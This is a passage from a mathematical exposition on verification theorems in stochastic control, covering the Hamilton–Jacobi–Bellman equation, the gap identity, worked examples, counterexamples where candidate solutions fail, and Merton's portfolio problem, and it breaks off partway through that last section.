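# Verification theorems in stochastic control and the certification of trained agents

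## What does a stochastic control problem ask, and where does the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation come from?

Stochastic control is the mathematics of steering a system under random disturbances. A policy may come from solving an equation or from training on simulated or recorded experience. In both cases, showing that no other policy does better requires a separate proof.

The survey *Controlled diffusion processes* dates the continuous-time theory to the 1960s, when it grew out of deterministic optimal control and the study of Markov decision processes (step-by-step decision problems with random outcomes). *An introduction to stochastic control and filtering* (Andersson, 2025) gives the example of a Segway, which falls over without active control and has imperfect motors that add noise. In finance, the system can be a portfolio's value and the action an investment decision.

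### The control problem

Let X(t) be the state of the system at time t, taken here as a single number. The agent chooses an action a, and the state moves according to

dX = b(X,a) dt + s(X,a) dW.

The function b, called the drift, is the state's average rate of change, and the function s sets the size of the random disturbance. W is Brownian motion, the standard model of pure noise. It is a continuous random path whose change over any interval of length h is normally distributed with mean zero and variance h, and is independent of everything that happened before the interval. Over a short time h, the state therefore moves by roughly b·h plus s times a random number of typical size √h.

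A policy is a rule that chooses the action from the information available so far, so it cannot use future noise. The theory compares only admissible policies, so "optimal" means optimal within that class, and the definition of the class varies. *On the smoothness of value functions and the existence of optimal strategies* (Strulovici and Szydlowski, 2015) requires actions from a fixed compact set (for numbers, a closed and bounded one) and a state equation with exactly one solution, determined by the policy and the noise together. *Continuous Time Finance* (Björk, 2017) allows only feedback rules, where the action depends on the current time and state.

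The objective of a policy π, started from state x at time t, is its expected total reward up to a fixed horizon T:

J(t,x;π) = E[ ∫ₜᵀ f(X,a) du + g(X(T)) ],

where f is the reward per unit of time and g a final reward. With no final date, one discounts instead and takes the expectation of ∫ e^(−ρu) f(X,a) du over all future time, for some rate ρ > 0. The value function V*(t,x) is the supremum of J(t,x;π) over all admissible policies.

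The value function has to be defined as a supremum because an optimal policy may not exist. Suppose the state follows dX = a dt + dW, the only reward is −X(T)², and the control a carries no penalty but must have a finite expected integral of a² over [0, T]. Under the policy a = −cX, the expected reward approaches zero as c grows, but no admissible policy reaches zero.

Charging for effort removes that difficulty. Björk's standard example is a vehicle that should stay near the origin without using much energy. In its simplest form, with Björk's costs turned into negative rewards, it reads

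dX = a dt + s dW, f = −(X² + a²), g = −X(T)²,

with s constant. Start at x = 1 with s = 1 and one unit of time left. Doing nothing earns −3.5 on average. The policy a = −X, which pushes back in proportion to the distance, earns −2. Whether −2 is the best possible is a question about infinitely many policies, and nobody can answer it by trying them one at a time.

### Itô's formula and martingales

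The way around this is to study how a function of the state changes as the state moves. For a smooth path the ordinary chain rule would do. Brownian motion is too rough for it: the squared change of W over a time h averages h, the same order of magnitude as the drift, so the second-order term of the Taylor expansion survives. Itô's formula is the chain rule with that term kept. For a function φ(t,x),

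dφ(t,X) = (∂ₜφ + Lᵃφ) dt + s ∂ₓφ dW, where Lᵃφ = b ∂ₓφ + ½ s² ∂ₓₓφ.

The formula needs φ to have one continuous derivative in time and two in the state. "Smooth" means exactly this from here on.

The dt part is a predictable trend, and the dW part is noise. The proofs take expectations to remove the noise, which works if the accumulated dW term is a martingale. A martingale is a process whose expected future value, given everything known now, equals its present value, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. The accumulated dW term is a martingale if the expected value of ∫ (s ∂ₓφ)² du is finite. It starts at zero, so its expectation stays zero.

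Without that condition it may be only a local martingale. This means that there is a sequence of stopping times (times recognisable from the information so far, such as the first moment a loss reaches n) that eventually reaches the horizon, and that the process is a martingale when stopped at any one of them. The unstopped process may not be a martingale. For example, a gambler might make fair bets on Brownian motion, raise the stakes without limit as a deadline approaches, and quit when one unit ahead. With suitable stakes, the gambler is certain to get one unit ahead before the deadline, so the expected gain is one even though every bet is fair. If the gambler must also quit after losing n units, the expected gain is zero, however large n is.

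### Deriving the equation

The derivation starts from the dynamic programming principle. Over a short period of length h,

V*(t,x) = sup over π of E[ ∫ₜᵗ⁺ʰ f(X,a) du + V*(t+h, X(t+h)) ].

In words, the best total comes from choosing well until t+h and then continuing as well as possible from wherever the state has landed.

This assumes that V* is finite. If the state grows at rate m whatever the agent does and the reward equals the state, then the total discounted reward is infinite whenever m ≥ ρ, so there is no finite value function to write an equation for.

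The principle also needs a proof, and Bouchard (2009), in *Weak Dynamic Programming for Viscosity Solutions*, describes it as "usually not that easy to prove". One half is simple, because no policy can collect more than V* after t+h. The other half requires combining near-optimal continuations, one for each state the system might be in at t+h, into a single admissible policy. There are uncountably many such states, and a careless choice of continuations may produce a policy so irregular that its expected reward is undefined. Bouchard lists two remedies, a heavy measurable-selection argument or a proof that V* is continuous. Continuity lets one cover the states with countably many small balls and use one continuation per ball.

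Granting the principle, hold some action a fixed from t to t+h and act optimally afterwards. This cannot beat the optimum, so

V*(t,x) ≥ E[ ∫ₜᵗ⁺ʰ f(X,a) du + V*(t+h, X(t+h)) ].

Now assume that V* is smooth. Itô's formula then expresses V*(t+h, X(t+h)) as V*(t,x) plus a trend and a noise term. The V*(t,x) on each side cancels, leaving

0 ≥ E[ ∫ₜᵗ⁺ʰ (f + ∂ₜV* + LᵃV*) du ] + E[ ∫ₜᵗ⁺ʰ s ∂ₓV* dW ].

Assume next that the noise term is a true martingale, so that the last expectation is zero. Divide by h and let h shrink to zero. If the limit may pass inside the expectation, which is a further assumption, the average over the short interval becomes the value at its starting point:

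∂ₜV* + f(x,a) + LᵃV* ≤ 0 for every action a.

For the best action, this should be an equality. Björk and Andersson show this by assuming that an optimal policy exists and repeating the calculation with that policy, which turns the opening inequality into an equality. A longer argument avoids the assumption when b and s are bounded and everything is continuous. Suppose that, near some point, the left side were below −ε for every action. Every policy would then lose at least ε per unit of time while the state stayed near that point. Because b and s are bounded, no policy can make the state leave the neighbourhood arbitrarily fast on average. All policies would therefore fall short of V* by at least some fixed amount, which contradicts the dynamic programming principle.

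The result is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation:

∂ₜV* + supₐ { f(x,a) + LᵃV* } = 0, with V*(T,x) = g(x).

In the discounted problem with no final date, V* depends on x alone and the equation becomes ρV* = supₐ { f(x,a) + LᵃV* }. The problem has changed from a search over whole policies to a search over single actions at each time and state, with a differential equation linking these choices.

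In the vehicle problem one can solve it by hand. Björk's method is to guess a quadratic function and fit the coefficients, which here gives

V(t,x) = −x² − s²(T−t).

To check this, we compute ∂ₜV = s², ∂ₓV = −2x and ∂ₓₓV = −2. The expression −x² − a² − 2xa is largest at a = −x, where it equals zero, and the remaining terms s² and −s² cancel. At x = 1, s = 1 and one unit of time left, V is −2, which matches the result above for the policy a = −X. According to Björk, very few control problems have explicit solutions, and most of those that do were to some extent "rigged" to have one.

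Smoothness is the hardest assumption to justify in advance, because it concerns a function nobody has computed yet. Strulovici and Szydlowski prove it for one-dimensional discounted problems under conditions that can be checked from the problem's definition. The action set must be compact, the functions b, s and f must vary with the state at a bounded rate and continuously with the action, the noise must stay above some positive level, and the state's drift must grow more slowly than the discounting. Then V* is finite and twice continuously differentiable, and it is the only solution of the HJB equation that grows at most linearly. If the noise vanishes at some states, it no longer smooths V* there, and V* may lack a second derivative. Viscosity solutions, a weaker notion of solution, cover such cases.

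### Necessary, sufficient, or only a candidate?

The derivation shows that if V* is smooth and the other assumptions hold, then V* solves the HJB equation. Someone solving a control problem needs the converse. They have found a function that satisfies the equation, as in the vehicle example, and want to know whether it is V*. The derivation does not establish this, because its first step assumes that the function is V*. Andersson calls the derivation formal and instructive only, and remarks that the theory proper normally runs in the reverse direction.

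Reference articles tend to call the HJB equation a necessary and sufficient condition for optimality, then say that in the stochastic case a solution is only a candidate and needs a further verifying argument. This can be confusing, but both statements are correct under the right hypotheses. The derivation shows that the equation is necessary if V* is smooth. Sufficiency comes from a verification theorem, which has its own hypotheses. In Björk's version, the solution must be "sufficiently integrable" and some action must attain the supremum at every time and state. A solution remains a candidate until someone checks those conditions for the problem at hand.

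The warning is about the stochastic case because noise adds a way for the argument to fail. It introduces a dW term whose expectation might not vanish. Without noise, there is no such term, and a smooth function changes along a path by the ordinary integral of its rate of change. The logical gap exists in both cases, though, and Kohn's *PDE for Finance Notes* (1999) closes it the same way in both. It derives the equation heuristically, then proves that a smooth solution with the right final values bounds what any control can attain.

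Even a candidate that equals V* may not yield an optimal policy. Strulovici and Szydlowski point out that the HJB equation can have a maximising action at every state while no optimal control exists. With only two actions, for instance, any policy that uses both must jump between them as the state moves. The jumps make the coefficients of the state equation discontinuous, so the usual guarantee that it has a solution no longer applies. According to *Stochastic Verification Theorems for Stochastic Control Problems of Reflected FBSDEs* (2023), most references do not construct optimal controls from solutions of the HJB equation.

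The HJB equation above contains no randomness, but "stochastic HJB equation" is also the name of a different object, a backward stochastic partial differential equation whose unknown is a pair of random functions. It applies to control problems whose coefficients are themselves random. *Viscosity Solutions of Stochastic Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations* (Qiu, 2017) studies this equation.

### Discrete time and learning

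A Markov decision process is the same problem in discrete time. At each step the system is in a state x, the agent takes an action a and receives a reward r(x,a), and the next state is y with probability P(y|x,a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything relevant. *Stochastic Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Sanchez-Betancourt and Knochenhauer, 2026) introduces the idea with a lemonade stall run for a week, where the state is the stock of ingredients and the action is the day's price and purchases. Demand is predictable in this example, but if it were random, the stall would be a Markov decision process. If yesterday's price also affected today's sales, it would have to be added to the state, which would make the problem larger.

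The Bellman equation is the discrete-time counterpart of the HJB equation. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 it reads

V*(x) = maxₐ { r(x,a) + γ Σ P(y|x,a) V*(y) },

where the sum runs over the possible next states y. It follows from the additive form of the objective: the total is today's reward plus a remainder that depends on today's action only through the next state. Over a fixed number of steps there is one such equation per step, and one solves them backwards from the last day. No derivatives appear, so with finitely many states and actions the worries about smoothness and about exchanging limits disappear. Letting the step length shrink, with the rewards and γ scaled to match, leads back formally to the HJB equation.

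Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding good policies from experience. The agent acts, and an algorithm records the resulting states and rewards and adjusts the policy, often by changing the weights of a neural network, to increase the total reward. Many of these methods don't require anyone to write down b, s or P. Control theorists usually minimise costs while reinforcement learning researchers maximise rewards, but as Cohen and colleagues note, this is only a change of sign. A more important difference for verification is that solving the HJB equation yields a policy and a function that may be V*, whereas training yields a policy and sometimes a learned estimate of its value that satisfies the Bellman equation only roughly. Running the policy repeatedly gives an estimate of its objective J. For the vehicle, the average would be about −2 under a = −X and −3.5 under doing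 nothing, but neither average gives any information about policies that weren't run.

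## What does a verification theorem prove, step by step?

A verification theorem gives conditions under which a candidate function w equals the value function V* and the policy derived from w is optimal. It bounds the reward of every admissible policy without requiring that any of them be run. Kohn remarks that the proof uses much the same tools as the derivation of the equation, namely Itô's formula and the fact that the noise term has expectation zero. But the proof applies them to w, which is known, and assumes nothing about V*.

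The theorem entered the textbooks with Fleming and Rishel's *Deterministic and Stochastic Optimal Control* (1975). Later papers often restate the versions in Fleming and Soner's *Controlled Markov Processes and Viscosity Solutions* (first edition 1993) and Yong and Zhou's *Stochastic Controls* (1999). The technical conditions vary from book to book, and Pham says in *On some recent aspects of stochastic control and their applications* (2005) that they should be adapted to the problem.

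### The theorem

The version below is written for a one-dimensional state and follows Pham's textbook *Stochastic Optimization*. It assumes that b and s change with the state at a bounded rate, with the same bound for all actions, and that the final reward g grows at most like x². A policy is admissible if it uses no future information and the expected integrals of b(0,a)² + s(0,a)² and of |f(X,a)| over the horizon are finite. Under these conditions, the state equation has exactly one solution for each admissible policy, and the largest value of X² over the horizon has a finite expectation.

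Now suppose that w satisfies three conditions:

1. It is smooth before time T and continuous up to and including T.
2. It grows at most quadratically: |w(t,x)| ≤ C(1 + x²) for some constant C.
3. It solves ∂ₜw + supₐ { f(x,a) + Lᵃw } = 0 at every state and every time before T, with w(T,x) = g(x).

Then w ≥ V* everywhere. Suppose also that:

4. Some measurable function â(t,x) attains the supremum at every time and state. (Measurability is a weak regularity condition, without which expectations may be undefined.)
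5. The closed-loop equation, which is the state equation with â(t,X) in place of the action, has exactly one solution from each starting point, and the resulting policy is admissible.

Then w = V*, and â is an optimal policy.

The theorem does not prove that such a w exists. Andersson's *Introduction to the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equation* summarises existence results from Fleming and Soner's book. One gives a unique smooth solution on the whole space if the action set is compact, the drift, noise and running reward are bounded and smooth enough, g has three bounded derivatives, and the noise stays above a positive level in every direction. Many problems with explicit solutions do not meet these conditions because their actions and rewards are unbounded. For them, one finds w by hand and then applies the verification theorem.

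### First half: no policy does better

Fix a starting time t and state x, and take any admissible policy π. Let X be the state under π and a the action it takes. The proof follows the quantity

M(u) = ∫ₜᵘ f(X,a) dr + w(u,X(u)),

which is the reward collected up to time u plus the candidate's value for the current state. At the start, M equals w(t,x). At time T it equals the total reward, because w(T,x) = g(x), so its expectation there is J(t,x;π). If M cannot rise on average, then J(t,x;π) ≤ w(t,x).

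Smoothness (condition 1) allows us to apply Itô's formula:

dM = (f + ∂ₜw + Lᵃw) du + s ∂ₓw dW.

By condition 3, the supremum of the bracket over all actions is zero, so the bracket is at most zero for any action π takes in any state it reaches.

The noise term remains. Since π cannot use future noise, the accumulated dW term is at least a local martingale. Let τₙ be the first time at which the integral of (s ∂ₓw)² reaches n, or T if that never happens. Stopped at τₙ, the noise term is a true martingale with expectation zero, so

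E[M(τₙ)] ≤ w(t,x) for every n.

As n grows, τₙ eventually reaches T. The proof then uses the dominated convergence theorem to conclude that E[M(τₙ)] tends to E[M(T)]. This theorem lets us exchange the limit and the expectation when a single random variable with finite expectation bounds every term. Here that variable is ∫|f| du + C(1 + max X²), where the maximum is over the whole path. The first part has finite expectation by admissibility. The second part comes from the growth condition and has finite expectation by the restrictions on the problem. In the example of the gambler who raises the stakes before a deadline, the interim losses have no such bound, so the expected gain jumps from zero to one in the limit.

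This gives J(t,x;π) ≤ w(t,x). Since π was an arbitrary admissible policy, V* ≤ w.

Shorter treatments often skip the limit. *Proof of the Verification theorem*, a two-page handout that accompanies Björk's book, says only that the noise term vanishes in expectation "under sufficient technical conditions". Treatments that do state the conditions can let the candidate w grow faster if they restrict the competing policies more. Andersson reports that Fleming and Soner let w grow like any power of x but admit only policies for which the expected integral of |a|ᵐ is finite for every m. *Partially observed controlled Markov chains and optimal control of the Wonham filter* (2026) also allows polynomial growth, in a problem where the state moves in a region with a boundary, and its proof shows that the behaviour of w near that boundary is irrelevant.

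The first half holds under a weaker assumption than condition 3. If ∂ₜw + supₐ { f + Lᵃw } ≤ 0 everywhere and w(T,x) ≥ g(x), the same steps show that w is an upper bound on V*, though it may be a loose one.

### Second half: the proposed policy attains the bound

We now repeat the calculation for the policy â. This requires condition 5, because without a solution of the closed-loop equation there is no state process. Condition 4 makes the bracket in dM exactly zero, so M has no drift. The same stopping times and limit then give w(t,x) = J(t,x;â).

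Since â is admissible, J(t,x;â) ≤ V*(t,x). Together with the first half,

V* ≤ w = J(â) ≤ V*,

so all of these are equal.

The argument does not use the dynamic programming principle, which takes a lot of work to prove directly. Andersson lists that principle among the conclusions of Fleming and Soner's theorem. The theorem also gives uniqueness, since any candidate that meets all five conditions must equal V*.

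The first half requires much more than the second, which concerns only one policy and the states it visits. The first half covers every admissible policy, including those nobody has thought of, and therefore every state that any of them can reach.

### The gap identity

The first half discards information when it replaces the bracket by its upper bound, zero. Suppose we keep it. Define the shortfall of an action a at time t and state x as

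δ(t,x,a) = supₐ′ { f(x,a′) + Lᵃ′w } − { f(x,a) + Lᵃw }.

This is never negative, and it is zero exactly when a attains the supremum. Because w solves the HJB equation, the bracket in dM equals −δ. Taking expectations as before gives

w(t,x) − J(t,x;π) = E[ ∫ₜᵀ δ(u,X,a) du ].

Under the conditions of the theorem, w = V*, so the left side is the optimality gap, V* minus the objective that π reaches. This gap equals the expected total of the policy's shortfalls over time. Gozzi and Russo, in *Verification Theorems for Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, call the cost-minimising version of this equation the "fundamental identity" and deduce both halves of the theorem from it. A similar identity holds in discrete time.

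The state X in the identity is the state under π, the policy being tested. So if V* is known, we can use any policy's own behaviour to compute its gap, without needing the path of an optimal policy.

Once w = V* is known, it also follows that a policy is optimal from a given start if and only if its shortfall is zero along its own path, with probability one and at almost every time. Zhang (2010), in *Stochastic Verification Theorem of Forward-Backward Controlled Systems for Viscosity Solutions*, derives this equivalence for a wider class of objectives. *Path-dependent Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equations related to controlled stochastic functional differential systems* (2012) states its classical theorem in the same "if and only if" form, for systems whose motion depends on their whole past. An optimal policy may therefore choose bad actions in states it never reaches, but the candidate w must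 still satisfy the theorem's conditions there, because other policies may reach those states.

### A worked example

In this example, the state follows dX = a dt + dW, with X(0) = 1 and T = 1, and the action a can be any real number. The agent is penalized a² per unit of time for effort and X(1)² at the end, so f = −a² and g = −X(1)². Unlike in the earlier vehicle example, there is no penalty for being away from the origin before the end.

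The HJB equation is

∂ₜV + supₐ { −a² + a ∂ₓV } + ½ ∂ₓₓV = 0, with V(1,x) = −x².

The supremum is at a = ½ ∂ₓV and equals ¼(∂ₓV)². Try V = −p(t)x² − q(t). Matching the terms in x² gives p′ = p² with p(1) = 1, and the remaining terms give q′ = −p with q(1) = 0. The solutions are p = 1/(2−t) and q = ln(2−t), so

V(t,x) = −x²/(2−t) − ln(2−t), with action â(t,x) = −x/(2−t).

It remains to check the conditions. V is smooth on the whole interval, since 2−t never falls below 1. For the same reason |V| ≤ x² + ln 2, which is quadratic growth. The action â is a continuous function, hence measurable. The closed-loop equation dX = −X/(2−t) dt + dW has a drift that varies with X at a rate of at most 1, so it has exactly one solution. And since |â| ≤ |X|, the expected integral of â² is finite and the policy is admissible. The theorem applies, and the best attainable reward from the start is

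V(0,1) = −½ − ln 2 ≈ −1.193.

We can confirm this directly for â. Under â, the final state is normally distributed with mean ½ and variance ½, so the final penalty averages 0.75. The effort term averages 0.443, for a total of 1.193.

Next, compare an agent that does nothing. Its final state has mean 1 and variance 1, so it earns −2, which is 0.807 less than the optimum. The gap identity should give the same number. In this problem the shortfall is a perfect square,

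δ(t,x,a) = (a + x/(2−t))²,

which is the squared distance between the action taken and the best one. With a = 0 it equals x²/(2−t)². Without control, E[X(t)²] = 1 + t, so the expected loss is

∫₀¹ (1+t)/(2−t)² dt = 3/2 − ln 2 ≈ 0.807.

Two other policies show how the loss accumulates:

| Policy | Expected shortfall at time t | Reward J | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, a = 0 | (1+t)/(2−t)² | −2 | 0.807 |
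| Constant push, a = −½ | t/(2−t)² | −1.5 | 0.307 |
| Proportional push, a = −X | ½(1+e^(−2t))·(1−t)²/(2−t)² | −1.284 | 0.091 |
| Optimal, a = −X/(2−t) | 0 | −1.193 | 0 |

The constant push is the best plan that ignores the noise. It agrees with the optimal action at time zero, so its shortfall starts at zero and grows as noise moves the state away from the planned path. The policy a = −X, which was optimal for the vehicle, pushes too hard at first here because only the final distance from the origin is penalized. It matches the optimal action only at the end.

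The bound holds only for admissible policies, which do not anticipate the noise. Kohn points out that this is why the noise term has expectation zero. An agent that knew W(1) in advance could push at the constant rate −(1 + W(1))/2 and earn −1 on average, which is better than the bound of −1.193.

Dropping the logarithm from V leaves −x²/(2−t), the value function of the same problem without noise. This function has the right final value and satisfies the HJB inequality strictly, so the first half of the theorem makes it a valid upper bound for the noisy problem. At the start it gives −0.5, which is 0.693 above the true value, so no policy attains it.

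If we change the final reward so that the agent receives 1,000 instead of −X(1)² whenever it finishes above 10, V still solves the differential equation before time T, but its final value is wrong for x > 10. The chance of finishing there under â is less than one in 10⁴⁰, so the average reward over many runs of â would still be near −1.193, in agreement with V. Yet an agent that pushes at a constant rate of 12 earns about 850 on average. Testing â alone would not reveal the error in V, because the error lies in states that â practically never visits. Checking the conditions in the first half of the theorem would reveal it, because they require w(T,x) ≥ g(x) for every x.

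### Pontryagin's maximum principle

The other classical approach to optimal control, which Lev Pontryagin and his students formulated in 1956, is to assume a policy is optimal and write down the condition that no small perturbation improves it.

In the worked example, suppose the agent pushes harder by a small amount ε during a short time h after t. The effort changes the reward by about −2a·εh. The final state moves by εh, which changes the expected final reward by about −2E[X(1)]·εh, where the expectation uses the information available at time t. At an optimum the two must cancel, so

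a(t) = −E[ X(1) | information at time t ].

The agent should always push with a strength equal to its current expected final position. The policy â does this, since the expected final position under â from state x at time t is x/(2−t).

The general principle expresses this with an adjoint variable p, the marginal value of moving the state. Here p = −2E[X(1) | information at time t]. At each moment, the action must maximise the Hamiltonian, which here is ap − a². When V* is smooth, p equals ∂ₓV* along the optimal path. According to Pham, researchers in the 1970s extended the principle to stochastic problems, but mostly to those where the action does not affect the size of the noise. When the action does affect it, a first-order expansion is not enough, and Peng solved the problem by adding a second-order adjoint variable.

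The principle's conditions concern a single policy and the path it generates (a random path, if there is noise), so applying them does not require solving a partial differential equation over all states. In general, though, the conditions are necessary for optimality but not sufficient.

The necessary conditions in the maximum principle can exclude very little, as a problem without noise shows. Let dX = a dt with actions between −1 and 1, start at ½, and let the only reward be X(1)² at time 1. The adjoint variable is p = 2X(1), and the action must maximise ap. The policy a = 1 ends at 1.5 and earns 2.25, which is optimal. The policy a = −1 ends at −½ and earns only 0.25, but it also satisfies the principle, because p is negative and −1 then maximises ap. Even a = −½ satisfies it. That policy ends at zero and earns nothing, the worst possible result, but p = 0 there, so every action maximises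 ap. A verification argument cannot certify either of these suboptimal policies. For a = −1, it would need a function with the value 0.25 at the start, and no such function can meet the conditions in the first half of the theorem, because a = 1 earns 2.25.

The maximum principle is sufficient for optimality if the final reward is concave in the state and the Hamiltonian is jointly concave in the state and the action. In the worked example, −x² and ap − a² are both concave, so the condition on a(t) is enough to prove that â is optimal. In the problem without noise, X(1)² is convex, so this result doesn't apply. Every stationary point of a concave objective is a maximum, so checking a policy against small perturbations is enough to show that no other policy does better. Without concavity, this needs a separate proof, which the HJB inequality provides because it holds at every state.

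Some problems can be approached only through the HJB equation. Du and Wei (2025), in *Optimal Control of SDEs with Merely Measurable Drift*, study systems whose drift and running cost may jump arbitrarily from one state to the next. Such functions have no derivatives with respect to the state, so the maximum principle does not apply. Du and Wei prove that the HJB equation still has a unique solution, in a weaker sense than the smooth one used here. They also prove that this solution is the value function and that a verification theorem follows.

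## When does a solution of the equation fail to be the value function?

Over a fixed horizon, the condition w(T,x) = g(x) requires a candidate w to equal the terminal reward g at time T. An infinite-horizon problem has no such condition, and its HJB equation may have smooth solutions that differ from the value function. A policy derived from one of these solutions can earn exactly the reward given by that solution and still be worse than doing nothing.

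### A counterexample

Let the state follow dX = a dt + X dW, where the control a can be any real number. The reward is −a² per unit of time, over an infinite horizon without discounting. Choosing a = 0 at all times gives a total reward of 0, and no policy can do better, so V* = 0.

The HJB equation is supₐ { −a² + aV′ } + ½x²V″ = 0. The supremum is at a = ½V′, which leaves

¼(V′)² + ½x²V″ = 0.

Both V = 0 and V = −x² solve this equation. For V = −x², the two terms are x² and −x², which cancel. This function is smooth and grows quadratically, its maximising action is a = −x, and the closed-loop equation dX = −X dt + X dW has exactly one solution. Under this policy E[X(t)²] = x²e^(−t), so the expected integral of a² over time is x² and the policy's expected reward is −x². The candidate therefore equals the expected reward of its own policy, and a simulation would confirm this. But doing nothing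 gives a higher reward from every state except zero.

To see where the proof breaks, take w = −x² and the policy a = 0. The process M(t), which is the reward so far plus w(X(t)), still falls on average, as the proof requires. Rearranging gives

E[reward up to t] ≤ w(x) − E[w(X(t))].

w bounds the objective only if the last term vanishes as t grows. Under a = 0 the state is x·e^(W(t) − t/2), which tends to zero with probability one because W(t) grows more slowly than t, but its square has expectation x²e^t. The expected leftover value is therefore −x²e^t, and the bound on the reward becomes x²(e^t − 1), which grows without limit when x ≠ 0 and so rules out no value of the objective.

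Very rare paths cause this. Starting from x = 1, half of all paths are below 0.007 at time 10, while E[X²] is about 22,000. Half of that expectation comes from paths with a combined probability of about one in eight billion.

A transversality condition rules out such leftovers. Biffis, Di Girolami and colleagues (2025) set out the usual two parts of this condition in *High risk aversion Merton's problem without transversality conditions*. With discount rate ρ, the first half of the verification theorem requires that E[e^(−ρt)w(X(t))] not settle below zero as t grows, under any admissible policy. The second half requires that it not settle above zero under the proposed policy. The function −x² meets both requirements under its own policy, where the leftover is −x²e^(−t), but fails the first under a = 0.

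Nor would it help to insist that the candidate grow more slowly. For every k > 0, the function

V(x) = −|x|/k + ln(1 + 2k|x|)/(2k²)

is another smooth solution with V(0) = 0. It grows only linearly, and it approaches −x² as k shrinks and 0 as k grows. Under a = 0 its expected leftover tends to −|x|/k, which is finite but not zero.

However, −x² is the value function of a different problem, one that allows only policies for which E[X(t)²] tends to zero. This restriction excludes doing nothing, and the leftover term vanishes for every remaining policy, so −x² is the best attainable reward. An author who restricts the class of policies until the proof works may therefore prove a correct theorem about a different problem.

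The condition is easy to check when w is bounded and ρ is positive, because the leftover then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ρt). If w is unbounded, one can make assumptions about the state instead. *Infinite time horizon stochastic recursive control problems with jumps* (Luo, Li and Wei, 2024) assumes that the drift pulls the state back strongly enough, relative to the noise, for the state's moments to tend to zero. In the counterexample, the second moment tends to zero under a policy a = −cX if 2c > 1.

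For some objectives, the usual transversality condition selects the wrong solution. One example is Epstein–Zin utility, in which satisfaction today depends on expected satisfaction later. In a London School of Economics thesis, Dang shows that the condition identifies the wrong utility process for the parameter values that matter empirically.

### How candidates fail

Leftover value is one of six common failures:

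| Failure | Mechanism |
|---|---|
| Several solutions | The equation only links the values of w at neighbouring states and times. Without the right end value, boundary value or growth limit, more than one function can satisfy it. |
| Leftover value at infinity | The expected discounted value of w does not vanish, so a bound on M gives no bound on the reward. |
| A local martingale that is not a martingale | The noise term has a non-zero expectation, so M can rise or fall on average even where its drift is zero. |
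| No maximiser | The function w may still be an upper bound, but it supplies no policy that attains it. |
| A closed-loop equation without a solution | A best action exists at every state, but no state process follows those actions. |
| A state that reaches the edge of its domain | Itô's formula applies only inside the domain, so w also needs the correct value at the edge. |

A solution can fail to be the value function even with a fixed horizon and no actions to choose. Let dX = X² dW with X(0) = 1, and let the only reward be X(1). The equation is ∂ₜw + ½x⁴∂ₓₓw = 0 with w(1,x) = x, and w = x solves it. This solution gives an expected reward of 1, but the true value is 2Φ(1) − 1 ≈ 0.683, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. They differ because X is a strict local martingale, meaning a local martingale that is not a martingale. Since X is also positive, its expectation can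 only decrease. The correct expected reward from time t and state x is x(2Φ(1/(x√(1−t))) − 1), which solves the same equation with the same final value.

Here the first half of the verification theorem still holds, since 1 is a valid upper bound, but the second half fails. The version of the theorem given earlier excludes this case by requiring the noise to change with the state at a bounded rate.

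*Valuation equations for stochastic volatility models* (Bayraktar, Kardaras and Xing, 2011) determines exactly when the pricing equation has solutions other than the correct option value in a family of models. When the payoff grows linearly with the asset price, the equation has a unique solution of at most linear growth if and only if the asset price is a true martingale. Otherwise it has several, and the correct value is the smallest non-negative one. When the payoff grows more slowly than linearly, the solution is unique whether or not the asset price is a true martingale. In these models, if the asset price fails to be a martingale over one horizon, it fails over every horizon, however short.

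When no action attains the supremum, a solution of the equation may or may not be the value function. For example, suppose an agent chooses a from [0, 1) and earns reward at rate a. With discount rate ρ, the equation gives w = 1/ρ, which is the value function even though every policy earns less than that.

An example without noise shows how a closed-loop equation can have no solution. Let dX = a dt, allow only the actions −1 and +1, and let the discounted reward be −X². The best action is to move towards zero. At zero, either action moves the state away and the policy immediately reverses it, so no path satisfies the equation. The value at zero is still 0, because switching direction fast enough brings the total reward as close to 0 as desired, although no policy achieves exactly 0.

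### Merton's problem

Several of these failures occur in a standard problem of mathematical finance. Merton (1969), in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty*, considers an investor who divides wealth X between a bank account with interest rate r and a stock with drift μ and volatility σ. The investor holds a share π in the stock and consumes at rate C, so

dX = [rX + π(μ−r)X − C] dt + σπX dW.

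Wealth and consumption cannot be negative. The objective is the expected integral of e^(−ρt)·C^(1−R)/(1−R) over all future time, where R > 0 measures risk aversion. The case R = 1 (logarithmic utility) needs separate treatment. For R = 2 the utility is −1/C, which is always negative and falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

An investor with twice the wealth can afford twice the consumption at every moment, which multiplies the objective by 2^(1−R). This suggests a value function proportional to x^(1−R), a constant risky share and consumption proportional to wealth. Substituting into the HJB equation gives

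π̂ = (μ−r)/(σ²R), Ĉ = ηX, w(x) = η^(−R)·x^(1−R)/(1−R),

where η = (1/R)·[ρ + (R−1)(r + (μ−r)²/(2σ²R))].

The formula holds only if η > 0. If η ≤ 0, the value is infinite for R < 1, and every strategy has value −∞ for R > 1.

Take r = 2%, μ = 7%, σ = 20%, ρ = 3% and R = 2. The investor then holds 62.5% of wealth in the stock and consumes about 3.28% of wealth a year, and w(x) is about −929/x. If we keep the portfolio and change the consumption rate to ξ, the reward is −1/(x·ξ·(0.065625 − ξ)) as long as ξ stays below 6.56%:

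| Consumption rate | Reward at wealth x | Yearly growth of the expected discounted leftover, in size |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −1,096/x | −4.56% |
| 3.28% | −929/x | −3.28% |
| 5% | −1,280/x | −1.56% |
| 8% | −∞ | +1.44% |

An investor who consumes 5% a year would need 38% more wealth to do as well as one who consumes 3.28%. This comparison covers only constant rates, but admissible strategies can also depend on time and on the whole history of prices.

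Herdegen, Hobson and Jerome (2021), in *An elementary approach to the Merton problem*, isolate three conditions under which the usual proof covers a strategy:

- (P) Wealth stays strictly positive.
- (M) The noise term in M is a supermartingale, a process that never rises on average.
- (T) The expected discounted value of X^(1−R)/(1−R) does not settle below zero as time goes on.

Condition (P) allows us to apply Itô's formula even though w is smooth only for x > 0. Condition (M) is enough for the first half of the theorem, which needs only an upper bound. Condition (T) removes the leftover term.

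For R < 1 these conditions cause little difficulty. Utility is then non-negative, so (T) holds. M is also non-negative, so the noise term is bounded below by a constant, and a local martingale with such a bound is a supermartingale. If wealth can reach zero, one stops the process when wealth falls to 1/n and lets n tend to infinity.

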